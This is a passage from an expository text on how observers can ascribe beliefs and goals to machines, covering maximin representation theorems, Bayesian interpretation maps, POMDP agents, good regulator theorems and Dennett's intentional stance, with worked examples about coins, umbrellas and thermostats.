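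The second step needs a rule connecting earlier beliefs with later ones, since otherwise the earlier beliefs could not be used to predict anything. McCarthy's criterion of reasonable change is too vague, so Brafman and Tennenholtz propose a condition they call *admissibility*. When new information arrives, the agent keeps all the plausible worlds that are consistent with it and drops the others. If the information rules out every world the agent had considered plausible, the agent is in a *revision state* and may adopt any beliefs compatible with what it now knows.

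A belief assignment is admissible if and only if some ranking of the possible initial worlds generates it. In each local state, the agent's plausible worlds are the ones with the best initial rank among those still possible. Suppose that A and B share first place and C comes second. The robot first believes that the can is at A or B. If it finds nothing at A, it believes that the can is at B, and if it finds nothing there either, it believes that the can is at C. A single ranking therefore replaces a separate list of beliefs for every situation the robot might encounter. This theorem assumes *perfect recall*, which means that the agent's local state contains all its previous local states. A robot that overwrites its memory doesn't have perfect recall, but a designer could provide it by having the robot keep a complete log.

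The rule would be of little use if few agents conformed to it, so they look for conditions on behaviour under which an observer can ascribe admissible beliefs. They find that admissibility is "almost free". If an observer can find beliefs that explain an agent's protocol at its first local state and at any later revision states, she can ascribe admissible beliefs to it at every local state. Besides perfect recall, the result requires finitely many local states, finite runs and a decision criterion that satisfies the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one action to another given each of two sets of plausible worlds should also prefer it given their union.

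The sure-thing principle connects plans made at the start with choices made later. Suppose the robot begins with the only best protocol for {A, B}, and then learns that the can isn't at A. If another way of continuing were now at least as good, the robot could have planned from the start to switch to it on learning this. By the sure-thing principle, the amended plan would have been at least as good as the original, contradicting the assumption that the original was the only best one. So the original protocol must still be best after the robot has learned something.

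The argument can fail when plans tie, because Brafman and Tennenholtz use "most preferred" to mean one of the most preferred. Under maximin, a plan that yields 5 in one world and 0 in another ties with a plan that yields 10 in the first and 0 in the second, because both have a worst case of 0. An agent could start with the first plan, discover that it is in the first world, and take 5 when it could have had 10. No belief about that world explains this choice. Their result holds when the initial protocol is strictly best, or when a criterion such as the average separates the two plans, but maximin with ties needs a further condition.

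They also describe a class of agents that an observer can treat as having admissible beliefs "even if their beliefs are actually not admissible". If behaviour grounds beliefs, it is unclear what "actually" refers to. It could mean a second belief assignment that explains the same protocol equally well, but then there is no reason to call either assignment the actual one. Or it could mean beliefs encoded in the agent's program, but then the program would ground beliefs instead of behaviour.

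The procedure for finding the beliefs starts by treating every initial world as plausible and keeps the largest subset under which the first action is best. It then follows the protocol through the later local states. If the action in one of them isn't best given the surviving worlds, it removes the worlds responsible and starts again. When no such state remains, it repeats the process for the revision states. The running time is at most on the order of *i² · m · c*, where *i* is the number of initial worlds, *m* is the number of local states the agent can encounter, and *c* is the time needed to find the most general belief in a single local state.

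With three initial worlds, *i²* is only 9, but *c* could be very large, because testing a belief means comparing the agent's protocol with all the others it could have followed. With four possible actions and ten local states, there are 4¹⁰ protocols, or about a million. Another theorem shows that, under the same conditions, an observer can use a utility function over single states, so she has to compare only individual actions and their immediate results. This new function reproduces the agent's choices, but it need not be the one the designer had in mind.

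### Which agents qualify

Brafman and Tennenholtz's 1994 adequacy results concern goal-seeking agents. Jérôme Lang, a computer scientist who built on their 1997 article, explains "goal-seeking" as having binary preferences, so every outcome is either a success or a failure. For such an agent, an action makes sense under maximin if it succeeds in every plausible world, or if no available action does.

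Most agents have more than two levels of preference. In *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) note that their 1994 theorem covered only utilities of 0 and 1, and they extend it to maximin agents with any utilities, provided no two are equal. Here the observer knows the agent's utility function and its complete policy. For every set of worlds the agent might consider possible, the policy ranks all the agent's actions, including those the agent would take only if the ones it prefers were unavailable. The observer asks whether some ordering of the worlds by plausibility explains this policy.

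The key step is to identify when an agent must be ignoring a world. The umbrella example shows this with its original payoffs, except that taking the umbrella now yields 5 on a dry day. Suppose a maximin agent knows only that it will either rain or stay dry, and she leaves the umbrella at home. If she had taken rain seriously, she would have taken the umbrella, since leaving it could yield 0. She must therefore have treated rain as less plausible than dry weather. An observer can collect all such cases and read a plausibility ordering directly from the policy.

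Beliefs that explain the policy exist if and only if the policy meets two conditions. The first is that the plausibility ordering implied by the agent's choices contains no cycles. If those choices implied that dry weather was more plausible than rain, rain more plausible than snow, and snow more plausible than dry weather, no beliefs could explain them. The second condition ensures that the agent chooses by the worst case among the worlds it considers plausible. Suppose it prefers action *a* to action *a′* in some situation, and let *s* be the plausible world in which *a′* does worst. Then it must still prefer *a* to *a′* when the only possible worlds are *s* and any one other plausible world.

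This is a much sharper test of adequacy than anything McCarthy or Newell offered, because an agent can fail it in specific ways. It also requires far more data than anyone gets by watching the agent. The policy has to cover seven situations if there are three possible worlds and more than a million if there are 20, and an observer sees only those that arise. Someone with the program could run it in each situation, but an observer without it can usually establish that the machine's behaviour so far is consistent with its having beliefs.

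Lang (2004), in *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, studied what an observer can learn from a partial sequence of actions. His observer watches someone move around a network of places labelled A to I and tries to infer the destination. The person starts at A and goes to D. If people always take shortest routes, the destination could be D, G or I. If they merely avoid routes with steps they could leave out, it could also be E, F or H. Suppose the person then goes from D to C. No shortest route from A starts this way, so no destination fits the shortest-route assumption. If people merely avoid steps they could leave out, and may reconsider as they go, E is still possible.

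Stronger assumptions about rationality let Lang's observer infer more from each step, but make it more likely that no goal will fit. If the observer assumes only that the person is satisfied with any route that eventually reaches the goal, almost any goal fits, and the person's movements reveal almost nothing. Whether a system passes this kind of adequacy test therefore depends partly on how much rationality the observer demands of it, and the model provides no independent way to set that standard.

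### Representation theorems

So far the observer has supplied the utilities. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that the classical theory of choice doesn't require this. His theorem concerns *acts*, which are functions from states of the world to outcomes. As Brafman and Tennenholtz summarise it, if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, including a form of the sure-thing principle, then the agent can be described as having probabilities for states and utilities for outcomes, and as choosing the act with the highest expected utility, even if it calculates nothing. A result of this type is a *representation theorem*, a proof that behaviour meeting stated conditions can be described as following a given decision rule.

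Their 1996 paper proves a similar theorem for maximin. Under maximin, an agent with a utility function *u(a, s)* of actions and states prefers *a* to *a′* exactly when the lowest value of *u(a, s)* over the states it considers possible exceeds the lowest value of *u(a′, s)*. They show that if there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent is never indifferent between two actions, a utility function that represents its preferences in this way exists if and only if its policy satisfies two axioms.

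The first axiom is *closure under unions*. If the agent prefers *a* to *a′* when one set of states is possible, and also when another set is, then it prefers *a* when the possible states are those in either set. This is stronger than Savage's principle because the sets may overlap. The paper gives the example of Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. He will eat an unmarked bar if he knows it is Swiss or American, and also if he knows it is Swiss or French. Closure under unions then requires him to eat it if it could be Swiss, American or French, and by the same reasoning, however many other countries are added. The chance that the bar is Swiss seems to shrink as the list grows, but Alex's policy ignores likelihood.

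The second axiom requires the agent's dislikes to be transitive. Suppose a woman prefers skiing to walking when it snows and walking to skiing when it rains, and chooses to walk when she doesn't know which it will do. She evidently dislikes skiing in rain more than walking in snow. Suppose similar choices show that she dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in rain. She should then dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in snow. So if she prefers walking to jogging when it is warm and jogging to walking when it snows, she has to choose walking over jogging when she doesn't know whether it will be warm or snowy.

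When there are only two actions, the first axiom alone is enough. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wears a sweater if it knows that the weather is cold, or that it is either cold or mild, and otherwise goes without. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) gives a procedure for constructing the utilities. The procedure assigns the top value, here 3, to the better action in each kind of weather, then ranks the mistakes by which one the agent avoids when two kinds of weather are possible. It gives the following values for the sweater policy.

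| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Go without | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These six numbers reproduce all seven of the agent's choices. If the agent knows only that the weather is cold or mild, the worst case is 2 with the sweater and 1 without, so it wears the sweater. If it knows only that the weather is cold or hot, the worst case is 0 with the sweater and 1 without, so it leaves the sweater off. As the number of states grows, a table of utilities quickly becomes much shorter than a list of choices. For two actions and 20 states, the table has 40 entries, while a list of the agent's choices in every state of information has more than a million. A description in terms of desires and a decision rule is therefore useful even to someone who has the whole policy.

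Savage derived both probabilities and utilities, whereas the maximin theorem derives only utilities and treats every state that the agent can't rule out as relevant. Savage's acts also include many that nobody could perform. Brafman and Tennenholtz preferred to rely on real actions, because an artificial agent's choice of action, such as the signals it sends to its motors, is the only part of its behaviour that can be physically observed.

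### What the observer has to suppose

In this model, an observer can infer beliefs from behaviour only after she has assumed a utility function and a decision criterion, and these assumptions aren't independent. An old objection to maximin compares an action that yields 1 in each of 100 states with another that yields 1,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. Maximin selects the first, which looks absurd. Brafman and Tennenholtz reply that it looks absurd only if the numbers are amounts of money. If they are utilities ascribed to a maximin agent, they mean only that the agent dreads the 0. A utility, they argue, has no meaning apart from a decision criterion. So an observer can't measure a machine's utilities under one criterion and then use the same numbers with another, unless the numbers have a meaning that doesn't depend on the criterion, as path lengths do.

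Behaviour doesn't always reveal the criterion either. *Minmax regret* compares each outcome with the best the agent could have obtained in the same state, and selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. With the original umbrella numbers, taking the umbrella on a dry day falls short by 6 and leaving it in rain falls short by 4, so an agent using minmax regret leaves it at home, while one using maximin takes it. But if leaving it on a dry day is worth 7 instead of 10, the first shortfall is only 3, and the agent using minmax regret makes the same choices as the maximin agent did with the original numbers. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that any policy that fits maximin under some utility function fits minmax regret under another, and vice versa. Behaviour can distinguish some other criteria, since a rule that weighs an action's best outcome against its worst can violate closure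 under unions.

The most serious difficulty is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. In one of Lang's examples, someone checks that switch *y* is on and then flips switch *x*. He may have believed that *x* was off and wanted both switches on, or believed that *x* was on and wanted only *y* on. Lang assumes that people's beliefs may be incomplete but are never false, so an observer who could see *x* could rule out one of these explanations. Anyone who wants to ascribe mistaken beliefs cannot make that assumption, and the possibility of mistakes was the reason for distinguishing belief from knowledge.

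Brafman and Tennenholtz showed in 2000 that if the observer may choose the utilities freely, an agent that ranks states by plausibility and applies maximin only to the most plausible ones can do nothing that an ordinary maximin agent couldn't. The observer can remove the beliefs by adding a large number to the utility of every action in the less plausible states, so that those states never contain the worst case. Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home whenever dry weather is possible, because she treats rain as implausible. If we add 20 to her utilities for rain, taking the umbrella yields 24 in rain and 4 if dry, while leaving it yields 20 and 10. A maximin agent who has these utilities and takes both kinds of weather seriously makes the same choices. The woman can therefore be described either as believing it will be dry or as having no opinion about the weather but greatly enjoying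 rain.

One can block this manoeuvre by attaching utilities to outcomes, as Savage did, so that the same outcome has the same value in every state. Suppose two bets pay nothing if it rains, but on a dry day one pays £2 and the other £1. A maximin agent who takes rain seriously is indifferent between them, because both have a worst case of nothing. If she prefers the £2 bet, she must be setting rain aside. Her preference is then evidence about her beliefs, because no change to the value of the prizes could explain it instead. But the observer has to assume that £2 is worth as much in the rain as in the sun, and needs choices between options that share the same outcomes in different states. A robot's ordinary movements rarely involve such choices, so an experimenter would have to arrange them.

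Otherwise, the utilities have to come from a source besides the choices. Brafman and Tennenholtz took them from the designer's purpose in building the machine. For a robot built to find a can quickly, 30 minus the length of the path is a reasonable guess at the utility, and the inference to {A, B} is only as secure as that guess. If the designer had also penalised travel over rough ground on the right, a robot that considered all three places plausible could have taken the same path along the left.

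## Grounding beliefs in internal states

Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer had to assume what a machine wants before she could infer what it believes. An observer who can inspect the machine's internal states can instead watch how they change as information arrives, and ask whether beliefs ought to change in the same way.

Michael Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, argued that a theory of agents needs such a tie to the machine. Logics of belief, desire and intention explain each attitude by a relation between possible worlds. In these logics, the robot believes that the can is at A if the can is at A in every world that the belief relation links to the actual one. A logician can put formal conditions on the relation, such as requiring it to link every world to at least one world, which keeps the robot from believing contradictions. But nothing in the robot's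 program fixes which worlds the relation links, so two logicians could write down different relations for the same robot, and no one could tell from its code that either was wrong.

Wooldridge called a theory of agency *computationally grounded* if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete computational model. He held that we can claim a theory expresses properties of real systems only if it meets this requirement. He had already pursued this aim in his 1992 doctoral thesis, where he built a family of belief logics whose semantics came from the histories a system produces as it runs. Knowledge based on local states is also computationally grounded, but it can't serve as an account of belief because it is never false.

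### A map from states to probabilities

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) proposed an account that does allow for mistakes. Their *machine* has a set of states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the next states, for each state and input. To interpret the machine, an observer chooses a hidden variable, a model of how that variable produces the machine's inputs, and an *interpretation map*, which assigns each machine state a probability distribution over the values of the hidden variable. That distribution is what the machine believes when it is in that state.

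A *consistency* condition restricts her choice. Suppose the machine is in state *y*, receives input *s* and moves to state *y′*. The belief that the map assigns to *y′* must then be the one that Bayes' theorem yields from the belief assigned to *y*, given *s*. If the hidden variable doesn't change over time, the condition is

*ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) · φ(s | h) / ψ(s | y)*

Here *ψ(h | y)* is the probability the machine gives to hypothesis *h* when it is in state *y*, *φ(s | h)* is the probability of input *s* if *h* is true, and *ψ(s | y)* is the overall probability the machine gives to *s* in that state. A more general version lets the hidden variable change at each step.

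Virgo and colleagues discuss a counter that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. An invented example with different numbers from theirs shows how the condition works. The counter goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails, so its state *n* is the number of heads minus the number of tails. In the observer's model, someone picked one of two coins and keeps tossing it. The first lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Since heads is four times as likely with the first coin, each head should multiply the odds that the first coin was picked by 4, and each tail should divide them by 4. If the odds are even at *n* = 0, they are 4ⁿ to 1 in state *n*.

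| State *n* | Belief in the first coin, if the coins are 0.8 and 0.2 | Belief in the first coin, if the coins are 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

With the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, suppose the counter is at 1 when a tail arrives. The probability of the first coin together with a tail is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of the second coin together with a tail is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the posterior is 0.5. The tail moves the counter to 0, where the map also assigns a belief of 0.5. The belief matches the posterior after any other toss too, although the counter only adds and subtracts 1.

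The last column shows that the same counter also fits a pair of coins that land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, for which the odds are 9ⁿ to 1. The odds at 0 don't have to be even, either. They could be 10 to 1, rising to 40 to 1 after one head, and every update would still be correct.

The condition excludes some readings. Suppose the observer reads the counter as having a belief about whether a coin is fair or lands heads with probability 0.8. A head should multiply the odds that the coin is biased by 1.6 and a tail should multiply them by 0.4, so one of each should multiply them by 0.64. But a head and a tail return the counter to its starting state, and the map gives each state only one belief, so this reading fails. A two-coin model in which the counter's belief varies fits only when one coin favours heads exactly as much as the other favours tails.

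A small change to the machine can also make a reading inconsistent. Suppose the counter can't go above 3, so it stays there when another head arrives. On the reading with the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, the odds in state 3 are 64 to 1, and one more head should raise them to 256 to 1. But the counter is still in state 3, so its belief is still 64 to 1, and the reading is inconsistent. The reading with the 0.9 and 0.1 coins is inconsistent for the same reason.

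Other readings are consistent with the cap. Suppose one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails. The counter is then certain of the first coin in every state above 0, certain of the second in every state below 0, and undecided at 0. Another head in state 3 leaves the belief unchanged, as it should. In the same state, the counter is certain that no tail will come, so a tail would be what Virgo and colleagues call a *subjectively impossible* input. Bayes' theorem specifies no posterior after an event of probability zero, so their condition allows any posterior. Brafman and Tennenholtz made the same allowance for revision states.

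A machine that stores both totals shows more clearly how far two readings can differ. One can read it as the simpler counter, ignoring everything except the difference, or as estimating the bias of a single coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose it has recorded six heads and four tails. On the first reading, with the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of about 0.76. On the second, if it began with every bias equally likely, the probability is 0.58. The machine and its state are the same in both cases. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's internal dynamics cannot settle which reading is correct, but they leave open that its designer's intention or its evolutionary history might.

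So the account only partly answers the grounding question. An observer can examine the machine to check whether a proposed interpretation is consistent, which she could not do with a logician's belief relation. But she still has to propose the interpretation, and every machine has at least a trivial one on which its belief never changes.

### Adding goals and actions

The counter forms beliefs but doesn't act on them. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended the account to machines that act. A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world directly. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action and receives a numerical reward that depends on the action and the hidden state. The world then moves to a new hidden state and produces a sensor reading, with probabilities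 that also depend on the action. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Such problems have a convenient property. The past matters to the best next action only through the current Bayesian belief about the hidden state, so a solution can take the form of a rule *π\** that gives the best action for each belief. This lets Biehl and Virgo define what it is for a machine to solve a POMDP. Its output must depend only on its internal state *m*. An interpretation map *ψ* must assign beliefs that update consistently, allowing for the effects the machine's actions would have according to the model. And in every state, the machine's output *ω(m)* must be the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

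*ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))*

Biehl and Virgo then define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of this kind. A machine isn't an agent on its own, and the same machine could be part of two agents with different beliefs and goals. They offer this as one possible definition, chosen because it can be made precise, and don't claim that every agent is rational or has beliefs and goals.

Suppose we give the counter an output, so that it bets in states 2 and above and passes in all others. A bet wins 1 if the coin is the first one and loses 5 if it is the second, while passing earns nothing. With the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, a bet has an expected reward of −0.2 in state 1 and about 0.65 in state 2, so betting from state 2 upwards is optimal. With the 0.9 and 0.1 coins, a bet in state 1 has an expected reward of 0.4, so an optimal counter would also bet there. The counter's actions therefore rule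 out the reading with the 0.9 and 0.1 coins, which was consistent with its updating.

That result depends on the stakes the observer chose. If a losing bet costs 10 instead of 5, betting from 2 upwards is optimal with either pair of coins, so both interpretations remain possible. The observer can choose the reward function as freely as Brafman and Tennenholtz could choose utilities. Biehl and Virgo point out that the machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. Looking inside the machine narrows down its beliefs but doesn't give the observer an independent way to find out what it wants.

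To prove that machines of this kind exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. A fixed formula updates the number after each input, and the machine switches from one output to the other when the number reaches 0.1188.

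Here the number is a probability, but the definition doesn't require that. The counter's state is a whole number that only encodes a probability, and two different internal states could encode the same belief. This matters for real machines because engineers rarely store beliefs in a form that people can read directly.

### Consistent beliefs can be wrong

None of these conditions mentions the machine's actual surroundings. Suppose someone connects the counter to a switch that sends heads and tails in strict alternation. The counter moves between 0 and 1, and on the reading with the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, its belief in the first coin moves between 0.5 and 0.8. There is no coin, and the counter will never detect the pattern because its model treats the tosses as independent, but its updating is still faultless. Virgo and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to be able to describe a system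 that reasons correctly in one environment and then ends up in another where the same inferences mislead it.

Likewise, a machine that solves a POMDP takes the best actions according to its model, but these could be poor ones in its actual environment. Biehl and Virgo go further and allow a machine with no outputs to have an interpretation on which it influences the hidden state, though such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

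The *free energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats a system's internal states as encoding probabilities about what lies outside it, but it relates the model to the world differently. The versions that Virgo and colleagues examined start from the system and its environment together, and assume that their joint behaviour has settled into stable long-run statistics. Those statistics determine which sensory states tend to accompany which external states, and this relationship serves as the system's model. A further function pairs each internal state with an external state, and the system's belief is a bell curve centred on that external state.

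A system described in this way can be wrong about the present state of its environment, since the curve may be centred in the wrong place, but not about how the environment works, since its model comes from the environment's own statistics. The counter wouldn't qualify anyway, because with a biased coin its count keeps drifting in one direction and never settles into stable statistics.

Tying the model to the environment has the advantage of removing much of the observer's freedom to choose between rival models, but it also rules out a common and useful kind of explanation. If a robot has learned the layout of one building and is then moved to another, the natural explanation for its collisions is that it still believes the old layout applies. Biehl and Virgo treat a model that matches the real environment as an interesting special case, and report that Thomas Parr has since considered models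 chosen independently of the environment in a setting closer to the free energy principle. An observer could also find the consistent interpretations first and then prefer the one whose model is closest to the real surroundings. She would still have to decide whether to compare the models with the machine's present surroundings or with those in which it acquired its habits.

### The demand for exactness

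In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them and what they are. The POMDP definition is precise, but few real machines could meet it because it requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action in every state. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that it does not cover approximate inference, whereas the free energy principle does.

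Virgo and colleagues proved that, for machines with separate, countable states, the consistency condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If a machine could move from any state to any other on any input, its belief never changes under any consistent interpretation. So if noise gives a counter's memory even a one-in-a-trillion chance of jumping to an arbitrary value on each toss, the counter has no consistent interpretation on which it learns anything about the coin.

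A standard that requires only nearly correct updating is difficult to define, because an acceptable error at one step can turn into a serious one later. When the capped counter stays at 3 after another head, its belief in the first coin remains at 0.985 when it should have risen to 0.996. That error looks small. But if ten heads arrive, followed by three tails, the odds on the first coin should be about 16,000 to 1, while the capped counter is back at 0, where it treats the coins as equally likely.

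Some apparent errors disappear when the observer attributes a different model to the agent. Suppose the actual coins land heads with probability 0.7 and 0.3. Someone who knows this and ascribes odds of 4ⁿ to the counter will think that it overreacts, since each head should multiply the odds by only 2.3. But 4 is the correct factor for coins of 0.8 and 0.2, so one can also describe the counter as a perfect reasoner with a mistaken model. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a general test for such cases, called *dynamic consistency*, which requires roughly that the choices someone makes after receiving a signal agree with those they would have planned beforehand. Anyone who meets this condition can be described as a Bayesian, perhaps with a mistaken view of how the signals arise.

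The requirement is weak for a single update. According to *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), a Bayesian description exists if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with every weight positive. The counter in state 1 passes this test. Its belief of 0.8 would rise to 0.94 after a head and fall to 0.5 after a tail, and 0.8 is the average of these with weights of 0.68 and 0.32, the probabilities it gives to heads and tails. The capped counter fails in state 3, because a head leaves its belief at 0.985 and a tail lowers it, so any average with positive weights is below 0.985. Interpretation maps are more demanding, since a single model has to account for the updates in every state. But an observer who sees only one or two updates will almost always find some model that makes them exactly right.

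### Replacing probabilities with possibilities

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the account by giving up degrees of belief. It replaces the map's probabilities with sets of possible states, much like the sets of plausible worlds in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model. The paper applies this idea to a principle of control theory, which holds that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that counteracts a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. It proves that whenever a controller has a model in that sense, it also has a consistent interpretation in terms of possibilities. The beliefs the controller has on this interpretation are limited. They change over time to keep up with the environment but don't depend on what the controller observes, like those of someone in a windowless room who keeps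 track of the time by counting seconds.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, dropped that limitation and relaxed two further demands. The machine may forget, so its new belief can be any set that includes all the states it ought to consider possible, even if it also includes others. The machine also doesn't have to maximise anything, but only has to stay within a set of situations that the observer specifies as acceptable.

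For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heat is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 23. Once this cycle is under way, the room is always at 19, 20, 21 or 22 when the heat is on, and at 20, 21, 22 or 23 when it is off. The interpretation assigns these two sets to the thermostat's two states as its beliefs. If the heat is on and the room doesn't reach 23 in the next minute, the thermostat could conclude that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22. But its state hasn't changed, so its beliefs again include 19. Exact updating would forbid this, but the relaxed condition permits it as forgetting.

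The theorem generalises the example to any deterministic machine that moves in discrete steps. Suppose some range of joint states of the machine and its environment is acceptable. If the machine can keep the pair within that range indefinitely from some starting point, it has a consistent interpretation on which it believes at every step that its goal is satisfied. The converse holds too. The model in this interpretation is the environment in which the machine succeeds, but the observer may have only imagined that environment, so the theorem isn't a return to the free energy principle.

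The relaxed conditions are easy to meet. A machine whose belief is always that every state of the environment is possible updates consistently, because the conditions allow it to forget everything. Only the goal requires narrower beliefs, and the observer supplies the goal. The theorem even applies to a doorstop, whose belief never changes, but Virgo and colleagues don't think anyone has to take such an interpretation seriously.

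The definition also suits goals of maintaining a condition better than goals of reaching one. McCarthy's thermostat turned on the heat because it believed that the room was too cold, but under this definition a thermostat has to believe at every moment that its goal is satisfied. That makes sense for keeping a room warm or an organism alive. It is less natural for the robot looking for a can, which acts because its goal is not yet satisfied. An observer would have to restate the robot's goal as something it can maintain, such as staying on a course that will end at the can.

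### Replacing optimal action with near misses

Another option is to keep the probabilities and relax the demand on action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by a failure rate and a maximum goal depth. For goals up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must come within a set margin of an optimal agent's. The definition makes no assumptions about the agent's rationality, but it compares the agent with the best possible performance in the actual environment. A machine that acts perfectly on a false model could therefore fail the test badly, so the test measures competence more than agreement between action and belief.

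*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead measures an action against the agent's own estimated belief. The gap is the expected value that the agent loses by taking its chosen action rather than the best single action given that belief. Suppose the betting machine, with the 0.8 and 0.2 coins and a loss of 5, bet in state 1. Passing earns nothing and the bet has an expected reward of −0.2, so the gap would be 0.2. If it passed in state 2, the gap would be about 0.65. The POMDP definition rejects both machines, but the second mistake's gap is more than three times the first's.

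The same paper distinguishes this gap from the value of knowing the true state. In state 2 the betting machine takes the best action available to it, so its gap is zero. If it could find out which coin it had, it would bet only on the right one, and its expected reward would rise from 0.65 to 0.94. The difference of 0.29 is due to ignorance, so the machine could not gain it by acting differently on its present belief.

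A graded measure of this kind can apply to machines that only roughly follow their beliefs, but an observer has to estimate the machine's beliefs and values before she can calculate it. If her estimates are wrong, a sensible action may show a large gap. With the 0.9 and 0.1 coins, betting in state 1 has an expected reward of 0.4 and is the right choice. An observer who sees that bet could conclude either that the machine chose badly or that she misjudged its beliefs.

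## Adequacy as predictive advantage and as a causal test

Even a doorstop can be consistently interpreted as having beliefs, so consistency alone can't distinguish systems that have them from systems that don't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different requirement, that treating the system as a believer should be a good way to predict its behavior. A doorstop fails this requirement because we can predict that it will stay by the door without attributing beliefs to it.

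### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies of prediction. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts from what a system is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook can predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips, although the prediction fails if the clock is full of liquid helium. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire, and predicts that it will act to further its goals given its beliefs.

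Dennett's predictor starts from the machine's situation and works out what it ought to believe and desire, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer watches what a machine does and solves for beliefs that would explain it. Dennett's predictor assumes that the machine believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience, and that it has the desires that are good for it. Ascribing a false belief requires a special history, such as a lie from someone the believer had reason to trust. If the robot's camera has just passed over the can at B, the predictor ascribes the belief that the can is at B and predicts that the robot will turn towards it. Her prediction can be wrong, so the strategy has a record of success or failure.

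Dennett claimed that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He tested the claim on the lectern in his lecture room. If we say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew it would, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them added no predictive power.

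Other cases are less clear. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths, and this helped explain how to protect a water pump. Dennett thought that sorting such cases into real believers and convenient fictions would be endless or arbitrary. McCarthy made a related point in his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), complaining of a "Socratic inquisition" in which one must give a verdict on belief in every possible state of the world. His reason was again that belief belongs to an approximate theory.

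Dennett nevertheless saw a large difference between thermostats and people. A simple thermostat would work just as well if someone connected it to a water tank or a train's speed control, so little about it makes its states about heat. Dennett then imagines giving it eyes that recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for another job without changing its internal organisation. Eventually, almost the only workable interpretation is that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room. So a criterion based only on prediction still demands a lot of the internal organisation of any system that meets it across a wide range of behaviour.

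### The Martian physicists

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a difficulty involving Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the particles involved. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us to predict what we do, just as an engineer does not need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on the usefulness of the intentional stance, we seem to have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

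Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a pattern that is there whether or not anyone uses it. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, or another broker's voice, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these alternatives have in common.

He also imagined a contest. A woman answers the telephone and says, in effect, that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive and that one of two people will get out carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the car's whole route, including a collision that it narrowly avoids. Without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic to him. (Dennett added that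 the Martian could hardly lack these concepts, because he has to apply them to himself and to anyone he bets against.)

Dennett concluded that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. For this to answer Nozick, the criterion must be that the stance predicts a great deal from very little information. It can't be that the stance predicts better than every alternative, since for the Martians it never does.

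### Real patterns

Dennett made that idea more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991). He considered pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Sending any such picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, sending that rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody has thought of that description.

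By this standard, a pattern can still exist in very noisy data. Suppose a quarter of the dots, in random positions, are the wrong colour. Listing the 225 exceptions at about ten bits each would take far more than 900 bits, but an efficient code needs only about 730, plus a few to state the rule. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. People often give up detail for a much shorter description, as when they report only that the picture has stripes.

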